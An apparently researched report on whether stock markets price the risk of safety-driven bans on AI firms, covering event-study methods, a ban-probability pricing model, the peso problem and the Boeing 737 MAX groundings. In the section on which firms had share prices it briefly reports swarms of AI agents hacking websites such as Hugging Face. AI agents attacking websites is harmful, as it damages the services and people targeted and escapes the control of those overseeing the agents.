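# Do financial markets price safety incidents and the risk of bans for AI firms?

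## The question, the firms and the event-study method

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price moves as investors revise their expectations of those profits. A government order that takes the company's main product off the market can destroy a large part of them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run this risk because the authorities may suspend a chatbot, automated agent or driverless car that causes serious harm, restrict its sale or ban it. Financial economists have tools for measuring how prices respond to such news, though they built most of them for other purposes, such as studying mergers and earnings reports.

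In this report, a "ban" is any government order that stops a product's sale, use or testing, temporarily or permanently. Examples include grounding an aircraft type, suspending a permit to test driverless cars and forcing a firm to withdraw an AI model. Firms can survive most bans. A firm's regulatory tail risk is the small chance of a ban that would cost it a large share of its value.

Whether markets price that risk is two questions. Investors may react to an incident, selling the share once the accident or order becomes public. They may also have anticipated a ban, in which case the price was already lower than it would have been for a firm with no such risk. A reaction is weak evidence of anticipation and can even be evidence against it. Suppose a share drops 20% on the morning a regulator orders a product off the market. Investors care about bans, but the order must also have surprised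 them, since a ban that everyone expected would have barely moved the price. They may still have accounted for the risk. If they had correctly put the chance of a ban at 2%, nearly all of the loss would still come on the day of the order. A small drop is also ambiguous, because the ban may cost the company little or investors may have sold weeks before.

### Which firms had a share price

Measuring a market reaction requires a daily price, but the companies responsible for several of the best-known AI incidents had no publicly traded shares of their own. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, but Uber did not go public until May 2019. Regulators suspended the California permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, in October 2023. Cruise was a unit of General Motors, so investors could sell General Motors shares, but the value of those shares depended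 mostly on profits from ordinary cars and trucks.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was private when its incidents occurred and still is. It filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, at a private valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Private valuations come from occasional deals with large investors, months apart, so they can't show a one-day reaction. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of everything then happening with safety. By then swarms of AI agents had hacked websites such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Neither company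 had a share price that could respond. The delay also creates a selection problem, because a firm that stays private while safety worries are high has no daily share price in the months most useful to study.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has traded on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT since 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and stood near $95 by mid-afternoon. By 4 December they had traded for eleven days. Events that affected Anthropic before the listing have no reaction in its own share price to measure.

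SpaceX, the other large newcomer, began trading on 12 June 2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, describes it as a rocket and AI company, so its share price reflects two very different businesses. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long price histories, but AI models are one of many product lines at each company.

News about a private firm can move other companies' share prices. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes how shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in early February 2026 after Anthropic, then unlisted, introduced a plug-in for legal work such as reviewing documents and sorting non-disclosure agreements. Although this example involves a product launch, researchers could study a safety failure at a private company in the same way, by examining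 the share prices of its listed partners, owners and rivals.

### How an event study works

Economists measure how share prices react to news with the event study, which splits a share's move on the day of the news into the part explained by the wider market and the part left over. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account of the method and traces it to a 1933 study of 95 stock splits. The form in use today dates from two papers of the late 1960s. The method assumes that investors act on news quickly, so that a few days of prices show what the news is worth to the firm's owners. Those prices reflect harm to anyone else only to the extent that investors expect the firm to pay for it.

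The researcher first finds the day investors learned the news and labels it day 0. The researcher then chooses an event window, which is the set of days around day 0 over which to measure the price reaction. The window [-1,+1] runs from the trading day before day 0 to the trading day after. It includes day +1 because companies and agencies often publish after the exchange has closed, so the price can't react until the next morning.

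The next task is to estimate what the share would have done without the news. A return is the percentage change in a price, here over one day, and the market return is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The market model links the two with a straight line:

R = α + β × M + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's return on the same day. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. Beta (β) is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. Epsilon (ε) is the part of the return that alpha and beta do not explain. Its standard deviation, the residual volatility, measures how far the share's return typically strays from the predicted return on an ordinary day.

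The researcher fits this line to an estimation window that ends before the event window begins. MacKinlay gives 120 days as an example and uses 250, about a year of trading, in a full worked example. If the two windows overlapped, the estimate of normal behaviour would include part of a crash on the event day, and the study would understate the effect.

The abnormal return (AR) is then a subtraction, the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

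AR = R − (α + β × M)

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window. To test whether the CAR differs from zero, the researcher divides it by σ × √L, where σ is the residual volatility and L is the number of days in the window. If the news had no effect, this ratio will fall between −1.96 and +1.96 about 95 times in 100. A ratio outside that range is significant at the 5% level.

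Suppose a firm has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha close to zero. A regulator suspends one of its products on a day when the market falls 0.5%, and the firm's shares fall 4%. The market model predicts a return of 1.2 × −0.5% = −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −4% − (−0.6%) = −3.4%. If the firm is worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $1.7 billion. With a residual volatility of 1.5% a day, the abnormal return is −3.4 / 1.5 = −2.27 standard deviations. A move that large in either direction would occur by chance on about one day in 43, so the result is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

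MacKinlay's illustration covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993, sorted by whether earnings beat forecasts, missed them or came in close. On the day of the announcement, companies with bad news had an average abnormal return of −0.68%, with a standard error of 0.10%, and companies with good news had an average of 0.97%. Effects this small can be detected only by averaging hundreds of announcements, which a study of a single case can't do.

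### How large a move must be

Reversing the same arithmetic gives the smallest move that a one-firm study can distinguish from noise. At a residual volatility of 1.5%, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed 1.96 × 1.5%, or about 2.9%. Over three days, the threshold is 1.96 × 1.5% × √3, or about 5.1%. It rises with longer windows and more volatile shares.

| Daily residual volatility | 1-day window | 3-day window | 5-day window | 11-day window |
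|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| 3.0% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |

So the −3.4% in the example passes the test if the researcher counts one day, but fails if the researcher counts three days and the other two are flat, even though the ban is the same.

A test that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that investors did not react. MacKinlay calculates how often the test detects a real effect. If the standard deviation and the true abnormal return are both 2%, a study of one event detects the effect 17% of the time, and a study of 20 events detects it 99% of the time. MacKinlay concludes that tests on one observation are unlikely to be useful. That is right for small effects, but a ban that cuts a share price by 10% or 20% in a day exceeds every threshold in the table's first column, so a single case can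 still provide evidence about severe bans.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Suppose a suspension truly reduces a firm's value by 1.5%. At the usual volatility, the study reports a significant fall only when chance adds at least another 1.4 points on the same day, so every significant estimate is at least nearly double the true loss. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, describe this upward bias in lawsuits over share-price losses, which usually allow the study of only one firm. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, derive corrections for it from the actual distribution of daily share returns. A report that a company "lost 4% on the news" may be inflated in the same way, especially if the figure became well known because it was large.

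An event's effect on a unit can be undetectable in its parent's share price. If a driverless-car unit makes up 5% of its parent's value and a ban halves the unit's value, the parent should fall by 2.5%, which is below the one-day threshold at 1.5% volatility.

Newly listed shares have no year of earlier returns from which to estimate beta. MacKinlay describes a fallback, the market-adjusted model, which sets alpha to zero and beta to one and so subtracts the market return from the share's, but advises using it only when necessary because the assumption can bias the result. On a quiet day the error is small, and the −3.4% in the example would become −3.5%. If the market fell 3% and the true beta were 1.2, the error would be 0.6 points. Fitting the line to the few available returns doesn't solve the problem. With ten daily returns and 1.5% volatility, uncertainty in the estimates alone raises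 the one-day threshold from 2.9% to about 3.6%, and a share in its first weeks is likely to be far more volatile than that.

The method also assumes that the news did not move the market, because the market return is meant to show what would have happened without the news. Johannesson and colleagues give two cases where this assumption fails. When Intel disclosed delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. This is a competitive effect, meaning a gain for rivals that may win the affected firm's customers. AMD's rise lifted any index that included it, so the model predicted too high a return for Intel and overstated Intel's abnormal fall. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, also rose, so the model understated Biogen's abnormal gain.

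A ban on one AI company could easily cause contagion, in which other firms' shares fall because investors conclude that they face the same risk. If that lowers the index by 1% and the banned firm has a beta of 1.2, the model will count 1.2 percentage points of the firm's loss as ordinary market movement. Johannesson and colleagues suggest dropping the affected peers from the index, trying several benchmarks and checking intraday prices.

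### What goes wrong, and how it shows in the data

The most common problem is other news on the same day. If a regulator suspends a product on the morning the firm reports weak sales, the abnormal return reflects both. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that event studies have little ability to divide a price move among several disclosures released together, some of which may offset each other. Unrelated news tends to average out in a pooled study, but Brav and Heaton stress that it does not in a single-firm study, and they think some courts expect far too much precision in separating its effects.

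Prices within the day are the best place to check whether other news contributed to a fall in the share price. If the share began to fall at 9.30 and the suspension order came out at 14.00, something else caused at least part of the fall. If the price drops twice, an hour apart, researchers may be able to divide the fall roughly between the two causes. If the company announces the suspension and poor sales in the same press release, price data can't separate their effects. In studies that pool several firms, the warning sign is an average effect that collapses when the researcher leaves out one or two of them.

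The event date can also be uncertain. A researcher may know when a newspaper printed a story but not whether traders had the news the afternoon before. The usual remedy is to measure returns over two days instead of one, which raises the significance threshold from 2.9% to about 4.2% for a stock with 1.5% daily volatility. MacKinlay considers this trade-off worthwhile. An effect is much harder to detect when the date is uncertain by weeks. With 50 firms and a true effect of 1%, the chance of detecting the effect is 94% with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

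If the event date is set too late, the CAR drifts down before day 0, and day 0 itself looks unremarkable. Even the earnings announcements show some of this drift, evidently because some investors had anticipated the news. The companies with bad news had already lost an average of 0.86% in abnormal terms over the 20 trading days before the announcement, about half of the 1.74% they had lost by the day after it. The earlier loss is only just significant, at about two standard errors.

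Share prices are especially likely to drift ahead of government action. MacKinlay counts regulatory change among the less successful uses of the method, because politicians debate a measure in public for months and prices adjust gradually as adoption becomes more likely. To avoid this problem, two studies of merger rules used the dates on which the odds of passage changed. Their results were largely insignificant, and it was unclear whether the rules had cost shareholders nothing or the dates had failed to capture the change.

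Safety bans often follow this pattern over a shorter period. An accident happens, an investigation follows, and the order arrives days or weeks later. The price fall on the day of the accident then already includes part of the loss from the ban, along with expected losses from lawsuits and departing customers. A study that looks only at the date of the order will therefore understate the cost of the ban, but the accident date alone isn't enough to separate fear of a ban from the other losses. It helps to measure both dates, as well as any day in between when officials said something that changed the odds of a ban.

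The last failure is choosing the events after seeing the prices. At the 5% level, a share with no unusual news will still show a "significant" abnormal return on about 12 of the 250 trading days in a year, and about six of those will be falls. A large AI company is in the news for some safety complaint nearly every week, so it is easy to match those six falls with complaints. People can do this honestly, because journalists tend to report the share price after an incident only if it fell.

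Several signs show that a sample was hand-picked. Almost every incident in it has a reaction. The window changes from case to case, perhaps one day for some incidents and five for others, and is always the length at which the fall looks worst. The test ratios cluster just past 1.96. The remedy is to use a list of incidents that someone compiled without looking at prices, and to fix one window for all of them in advance. Running the same test on randomly chosen dates then shows how often the method finds a reaction by chance.

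## Theory: how the chance of a ban enters a share price

An event study measures how far a price moved. To infer investors' beliefs about a ban from that move, a researcher also needs a theory of what the price reflected before the news.

Take a company that faces one possible ban. Call its value without a ban V, the loss that a ban would cause L, and the probability of a ban p. The company will be worth V if no ban comes and V − L if one does. An investor who cares only about the average outcome will pay the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities:

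P = (1 − p) × V + p × (V − L) = V − p × L

The price is the share's value without a ban, minus the probability of a ban times the loss it would cause. The formula ignores interest and assumes, for now, that investors want no extra reward for bearing the risk.

Suppose V is 100, L is 40 and p is 5%. The price is 100 − 0.05 × 40 = 98. The company's product then causes a serious accident, and investors raise the probability of a ban to 15%. The price drops to 94, a fall of about 4%. If the regulator then bans the product, the price drops from 94 to 60, a fall of about 36%. If the ban had come without warning, the price would have dropped from 98 to 60, a fall of about 39%.

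On the day of the ban, the share price falls by (1 − p) × L, the part of the loss that investors had not yet taken into account. If they had put the probability at 95%, the price had already fallen to 62, and the ban lowers it by only the last 2 points, or about 3%. In total, the owners lose 40% of the company's value, whatever the probability was.

Borochin, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events*, measured how much of an event's effect a standard event study can miss when investors already expect the event. They studied the US corporate tax cut of December 2017, which was good news for companies, but the same arithmetic applies to a ban. They estimate that investors put the chance of the law passing at about 95% throughout the 30 trading days before the president signed it. A standard event study of their 100 large companies finds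 an average gain of 0.68%, while they estimate the law's full effect at 12.36%. The two figures are consistent, because if investors already expect a 12.36% gain with 95% probability, prices rise only about 0.55% more when the law becomes certain.

### Separating the probability from the loss

After an accident, the price falls by the change in p times L, and price data show only that product, not its two factors. In the example, a 4% fall came from a 10-point rise in the probability of a ban that would cost 40. The same fall would need a rise of about 41 points, from 5% to 46%, if the ban would cost only 10, and a rise of 5 points if it would cost 80. A regulator would want to know whether investors think a mild ban is almost as likely as not or a ruinous one is still unlikely, but the fall in the share price is the same in both cases. Borochin and colleagues call a small effect and a well-anticipated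 large one "observationally equivalent".

If repairs, lawsuits and departing customers explain 3 of the 4 points, only 1 point reflects the risk of a ban, and the probability of a ban has risen by 2.5 points instead of 10.

When a business unit makes up 5% of its parent's value, a ban that halves the unit's value has too small an effect to detect in the parent's share price. An accident that only makes a ban more likely has an even smaller effect. If the accident raises the probability of a ban from 5% to 15%, and the ban would cut the unit's value by 40%, the parent's shares fall by 0.2%. Even closing the unit permanently would lower the parent's share price by less than 5%. A flat share price at a large parent is therefore no evidence that investors think the unit is safe.

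Prediction markets can sometimes supply the probability of a ban. They trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the event's probability. If a contract on the ban rises from 5 to 15 cents while the company's value falls by 4, the implied loss from a ban is 4 / 0.10 = 40. Borochin and colleagues point out that this works only for events that people bet on, and that prediction markets are thinner than stock markets.

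Option prices can also reveal both the chance of a ban and how far the shares would fall. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. For example, two companies' shares might both trade at 98, with company A facing a 5% chance of a ban that would lower its share price by 40, and company B a 20% chance of one that would lower it by 10. If everyday price swings are ignored, a put on A with a strike of 80 that expires after the regulator's decision pays 20 if the ban comes, so it is worth 5% of 20, or 1. The same put on B is worth nothing, because B's shares would fall only to 90. A put on A with a strike of 70 pays 10 after a ban, so it is worth 0.50. An investor who sees only the prices of the two puts on A can work backwards. The put with the higher strike pays 10 more after a ban and is worth 0.50 more, so the chance of a ban is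 5%. At that probability, a put worth 1 must pay 20, so A's shares would fall to 60.

Borochin and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation. Their model has five unknowns: the probability of the event, the share's value with and without it, and the share's volatility in each case. They solved for these using the prices of the share and six call options (options to buy the share). They preferred calls to puts (options to sell) because investors trade puts less and because limits on betting against shares can distort put prices. The method needs a clear period in which investors are waiting for a yes-or-no decision, such as when a tax bill is before Congress. It therefore doesn't suit a ban that might come at any time, after an accident that has not yet happened.

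### Rules that help the owners, and losses that never reach them

Regulation can raise the value of the firms it covers. *The Effects of Economic Regulation* (Joskow and Rose, 1987) surveys the evidence, including Rose's event study of American trucking. When the government loosened its control of the industry from the late 1970s, shares in general freight carriers lost 15% to 19% of their value, because the old rules had kept competitors out. *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager, 1989) found that railroad shares rose when Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 to regulate railroads, and fell in the 1890s when the courts cut back the regulator's powers.

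An AI accident could have a similar side effect if it led to a licensing system that only large developers could afford. Suppose an accident creates a 20% chance of such a system, which would be worth 10 to the company. That chance adds 2 to the company's value and cancels half of the 4-point fall. A researcher who saw the net fall of 2 might conclude that investors had barely changed their view of a ban.

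The accident can affect a rival's value in two opposite ways. If it makes a ban on the first company 10 percentage points more likely, and the rival would gain 10 by taking over that company's customers, the rival's value rises by 1 (the competitive effect). Investors may also decide that a ban on the rival's own product, which would cost it 40, is now 2.5 percentage points more likely, which lowers its value by 1 (the contagion effect). The rival's share price then doesn't move, even though both effects are present.

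Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1% chance of an accident that does 500 of damage, in a country whose courts would order it to pay in full. The expected damage is 5, but the share price reflects only 1 of it, because the owners can lose at most 100 and the other 400 falls on victims, insurers, lenders or taxpayers. Debt further reduces the amount shareholders can lose. If lenders had supplied 80 of the company's 100 and shareholders 20, a ban costing 40 would wipe out the shares and leave the lenders with 60 of the 80 they are owed. Half of the ban's cost would then show up in the company's bonds.

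The formula has no term for external harm, meaning damage to other people that the company does not pay for. If two products have the same probability of a ban and the same loss from it, the two companies' prices carry the same discount, even if one product's failure would injure ten people and the other's ten thousand. Greater harm lowers the price only if it makes a ban or a damages award more likely or more expensive. Joskow and Rose list such harm among the standard reasons for governments to regulate. A ban is one way that harm to others becomes a loss to shareholders, and the price depends on what investors expect officials to do about the harm.

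### The risk premium

Most investors dislike risk, so they may pay less than V − p × L for a share that a ban could harm. The extra return they earn by paying less is the risk premium. If they pay 97 instead of 98 in the first example, a researcher who overlooks the premium will calculate a probability of 3 / 40, or 7.5%, when investors believe it is 5%.

Standard theory holds that investors demand a premium only for risks they cannot diversify away. An investor with equal amounts in 100 companies' shares loses 0.4% of the portfolio if a ban cuts one company's share price by 40%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) presented a simulation in which 100 companies' shares each faced their own random jumps. The combined portfolio had a kurtosis of 3.17, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, where a higher kurtosis means extreme returns are more common. By this reasoning,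 a ban that hits one company should carry almost no premium.

Government decisions that affect many companies at once are different. The best-known theory of them is in Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi's *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012). In their model, the government tends to change its policy after a downturn in the private sector, and share prices fall on average when it announces the change. The expected fall is larger when investors were more uncertain about the government's policy, and when the downturn was short or shallow, because the change is then more of a surprise. Investors know that prices may jump on the day of a decision, and on average they demand a premium for that risk.

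*Political uncertainty and risk premia* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2013) extends the theory to political news that arrives before any decision. Investors in a weak economy expect the government to step in, which protects share prices much as a put option would. Uncertainty about what the government will do makes that protection less valuable, so the risk premium is largest when the economy is weak. Shares also become more volatile and move together more closely. Pástor and Veronesi report market data consistent with these predictions. An earlier version (Pástor and Veronesi, 2011) adds that the market's response to an announcement is a poor guide to a policy's merits, since deeper reforms tend to get worse responses, so a drop in AI shares on the day of a new safety law would not show that the law was a mistake.

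Their theory concerns policy for a whole economy, so it would apply to a general halt on advanced AI, which could hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders together. It has little bearing on the suspension of one company's chatbot, unless investors see the suspension as the first of many.

### The peso problem

A share price that correctly reflects the risk of a ban can look too low for years if no ban comes. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year of a ban that would cut its share price from 100 to 60. A fair price at the start of each year is 98, because investors then have a 95% chance of gaining 2 and a 5% chance of losing 38. In each year without a ban, they earn about 2% more than they would on a similar company with no such risk. The chance of ten years without a ban is about 60%. A researcher who looks back over such a decade will wrongly conclude that the shares were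 too cheap and investors too pessimistic.

Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso market, where they first noticed it. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains more generally that when prices allow for an unlikely extreme outcome, markets can "look flawed, even if they are not". Evans, in *Peso Problems*, shows how the same effect can make investors' behaviour appear to contradict rational expectations.

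In the peso problem, the extra return comes from having too few bans in the sample, and a long enough record would remove it. Over many companies and many years, the 2-point gains in 95% of cases and the 38-point losses in the other 5% cancel out. A true risk premium would remain in the average even after all the bans were counted. Telling the two apart takes a record with a fair number of bans, which AI companies don't yet have. Without that record, it is also hard to detect a price that ignores the risk altogether, because shares that trade at 100 when they should trade at 98 will look correctly priced in every year without a ban.

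### Why gradual regulation is hard to detect

In 1981 the economist G. William Schwert set out how researchers could use share prices to study regulation, and Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* notes that many studies have since followed his suggestion. Share prices are useful for this because they reflect a rule's expected cost as soon as investors foresee it, years before it appears in the accounts. This early reaction also creates the dating problem that MacKinlay describes.

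Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested the approach on twenty major changes in regulation since 1887, taking the announcement dates from standard sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. The tests had "surprisingly little ability to detect the effects of regulation" with either daily or monthly data. Investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements in cases where it was unclear when expectations had changed.

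The formula shows how a large loss can escape detection when it arrives in small steps. Suppose that over a year, forty pieces of news raise the probability of a ban from zero to certainty in equal steps of 2.5 points. With a loss of 40, each step takes 1 off the price, a fall of between 1.0% and 1.6%. None of these falls reaches the 2.9% threshold, so forty separate event studies would probably find nothing, although the owners lost 40% of the company's value. Adding up the abnormal returns for the whole year helps only a little, because the threshold for a 250-day window at the same volatility is about 46%. The forty falls total 51%, just above that threshold, but with a loss of 25 they would total only 29%.

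Joskow and Rose conclude from this literature that the method suits agency decisions better than legislation, because investors tend to foresee votes in Congress. That is encouraging for studying safety bans, since an agency can ground an aircraft or suspend a permit overnight, whereas an AI statute may take years to pass.

Another approach uses a political surprise, as *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* does with the 2016 US presidential election, whose result few investors expected. It treats the share-price moves that followed as a measure of what companies stood to gain from lighter regulation. Borochin and colleagues object that such estimates hold only for the winning party's particular platform. Even studies of a well-defined ban can disagree. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined the 1971 US ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television,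 and the results conflicted with those of an earlier study.

### Two readings of a small reaction

Suppose an AI product causes a serious accident and the company's share price doesn't move. Investors may have known the product was dangerous and already put the chance of a ban at 15%, so the accident was the kind of event they expected and the price stayed at 94. Or they may never have thought about a ban, and the price stayed at 100. These two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next.

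| Observation | Risk already in the price | Investors ignored the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after the accident | 94 | 100 |
| The regulator bans the product | Falls 36%, to 60 | Falls 40%, to 60 |
| The regulator rules out a ban for good | Rises 6%, to 100 | No change |
| Value of a put with a strike of 80 before the decision | 3 | 0 |

The price fall at the ban itself draws the most attention but is the least useful for distinguishing the two readings. They predict falls of 36% and 40%, and nobody knows the true loss precisely enough to tell which reading is right.

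Good news is more informative. When the regulator unexpectedly clears the product, the shares should rise by 6% if investors had allowed for a ban and not move if they hadn't. If investors had put the chance of a ban at only 5%, the rise would be 2%, and a researcher would need to pool several such cases to detect it.

Option prices are useful because they are available before anything happens. In practice, a put with a strike of 80 on a share trading at 100 is worth something for any company, because any share can fall by a fifth for ordinary reasons. To detect the risk of a ban, researchers can therefore compare the put with puts on similar companies that face no ban, or compare puts on the same company that expire just before and just after the regulator's decision. If investors are ignoring the risk, neither comparison will show a gap.

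If there is no gap, investors may have been careless, or they may have considered the risk and correctly concluded that the authorities would not act. We can tell which only from how often similar accidents led to bans. If 15 of every 100 did, a share price with no discount for that risk was too high.

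## Single-case evidence: the Boeing 737 MAX groundings

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fullest test of whether investors anticipate a ban, because the first of two crashes gave them a warning. On 29 October 2018, a nearly new MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a second, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Within three days of the second crash, most of the world's aviation regulators had grounded the MAX, with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) among the last. Investors who suspected a design fault after the first crash had more than four months to sell before the second.

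The MAX was also a large enough part of Boeing's business to affect its share price. Boeing had more than 5,000 orders for it and a backlog worth nearly $500 billion at list prices (Shivdas, 2019, *Boeing shares, vanguard of the Dow, hit hard*).

### Boeing's share price from the first crash to the return to service

The table compares Boeing's return with that of the S&P 500. The last column gives the abnormal return from the market model, with alpha set to zero and a beta of 1.13. *Volatility Analysis of Boeing and the 737 Max Crashes*, a study by Fitzmaurice and McSorley, two undergraduates at Trinity College Dublin, estimated that beta from monthly returns between 2010 and 2019.

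| Date | Event | Boeing | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | −6.6% | −0.7% | −5.8% |
| 29 October to late November 2018 | Investigation begins; no grounding | −12% | about −1% | about −11% |
| 24 December 2018 to 8 March 2019 | Recovery, with a record high on 1 March | +44% | +17% | about +25% |
| 11 March 2019 | First trading day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash; China and Indonesia ground the MAX | −5.3% | +1.5% | −7.0% |
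| 12 March 2019 | The European Union, India and others ground it | −6.1% | +0.3% | −6.4% |
| 13 March 2019 | The United States grounds it | +0.5% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| 16 December 2019 | Boeing says it will halt MAX production | −4.3% | +0.7% | −5.1% |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts the US grounding | −3.2% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

Fitzmaurice and McSorley put the variance of Boeing's daily returns at about 3 for most of the period from October 2018 to March 2019, or a volatility of about 1.7% a day. At that level, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed 3.4% in either direction to be significant. The abnormal returns on the first day after each crash and on 12 March were well over this threshold, but the one on the day of the US grounding was far too small.

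Investors took time to settle on a price for Boeing on 11 March. Groundings had already begun in China, Indonesia and Ethiopia when the New York market opened, and Boeing was down 12.7% 15 minutes into trading, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019). By the close, the shares had recovered nearly two-thirds of the day's worst loss. The chief investment strategist of Tengler Wealth Management, which had Boeing among its largest holdings, told Shivdas that the company would fix what was "largely a software and training issue". Morgan Stanley's analyst called the fall a likely buying opportunity.

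On 12 March there was no new accident, but there were more bans. Katz, Jasper and Johnsson (2019), in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*, describe the FAA as increasingly isolated as the European Union and India joined the countries that had suspended flights. Boeing's −6.4% return that day is therefore the cleanest measure of what the bans themselves cost. It may also reflect investors taking the bans as evidence that the aircraft was defective, which would cost Boeing money whether or not the aircraft could fly.

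Boeing's shares rose slightly on 13 March, when the US grounded the plane. Investors had already stopped expecting the FAA to hold out, so an event study that used only that date would find no loss from the US grounding. Over the three days, the abnormal returns sum to about −14%, or some $33 billion of Boeing's initial market value of about $240 billion. The actual fall in market value was smaller, at almost $27 billion over the first two days, because the rest of the market was rising.

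Investors do not seem to have foreseen how long the ban would last. Analysts at Canaccord Genuity, cited by Fitzmaurice and McSorley, thought the MAX might fly again within six to eight weeks in the best case, but it took 20 months. The shares were near $350 by the summer of 2019, about 20% below their level before the crisis according to the Seattle radio station KUOW, and they fell again when Boeing stopped production. They also fell on the day the FAA lifted the order, but press reports had pointed to that date more than a week earlier, and by then the pandemic had cut demand for new aircraft.

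### What the record high implies about the chance of a ban

Boeing's shares touched a record $446.01 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash, then fell for five straight trading days to close at $422.54 on 8 March. In July 2025, the 1 March close was still the highest in the company's history, according to Macrotrends' *Boeing*, which adjusts its prices for dividends.

Investors may still have seen a small chance of a ban. If a ban would cut Boeing's value by 14%, about the abnormal loss over the three days in March, a 5% chance of one would take about $3 off a $422 share. That is less than half of an ordinary day's movement, and too small to detect in a share that had risen 44% since Christmas Eve.

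A high probability is easier to rule out. If investors had put the chance of a ban at 50%, the discount would have been 7%, and Boeing would have been worth about $454 a share without the risk. That is more than brokers' average forecast of $446.50 for the share price a year later. So investors either thought a ban was fairly unlikely or were far more optimistic than the brokers about everything else.

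Traders' positions suggest the same. Only 0.8% of Boeing's freely traded shares were on loan to short sellers, who profit when a price falls, and that number had dropped 16% in the latest reporting period. No broker had recommended selling since July 2017. The largest open position in the March options was in calls with a strike of $445, which traders had mostly sold, betting that the price would not go much higher. This is weak evidence about fear of a crash, because investors would insure against one by buying puts.

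Fitzmaurice and McSorley tested whether the two crashes caused a lasting rise in the volatility of Boeing's shares. Using 123 trading days of returns, they fitted a model in which each day's volatility depends on recent shocks. The first crash produced a spike in volatility that wore off within two days, and the second produced no lasting rise. They conclude that investors' view of Boeing's risk barely changed.

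The finding about the first crash fits the other evidence. The finding about the second crash is much weaker, because the paper's daily data stop at the end of March 2019, before investors learned that the MAX would stay grounded for more than a year. The paper also finds a beta of 1.48 in this period, against 1.13 over the longer run, and interprets it as a sign of greater risk. But the whole market was unusually turbulent in late 2018, and a ban on one aircraft type has little to do with overall market movements, so the higher beta is weak evidence about whether investors feared a ban.

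Precedent suggests it was reasonable for investors to consider a ban unlikely. Two older 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994 because of the same rudder fault, killing everyone on board, but the FAA never grounded the type, which became one of Boeing's most successful. To estimate the risk of a ban in February 2019, an investor had to multiply the chance of a second MAX crash before Boeing fixed the software by the chance that regulators would then act, and neither looked high from the outside.

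### What the FAA knew and investors did not

The FAA had estimated the first of those chances itself. On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, its staff completed a standard calculation of the risk to the MAX fleet. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they assumed that Boeing would eventually have 4,800 of the aircraft flying and that one flight crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated in error. Without a change to the software, they expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the number of crashes at 15.4.

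The committee puts that lifetime at 30 years, which works out to one crash every two years, while Marco News puts it at about 45 years.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it had issued an emergency directive that told airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover if the aircraft's nose pitched down, and it expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. Investors could read the directive, which FlightGlobal notes didn't mention MCAS, but not the estimate.

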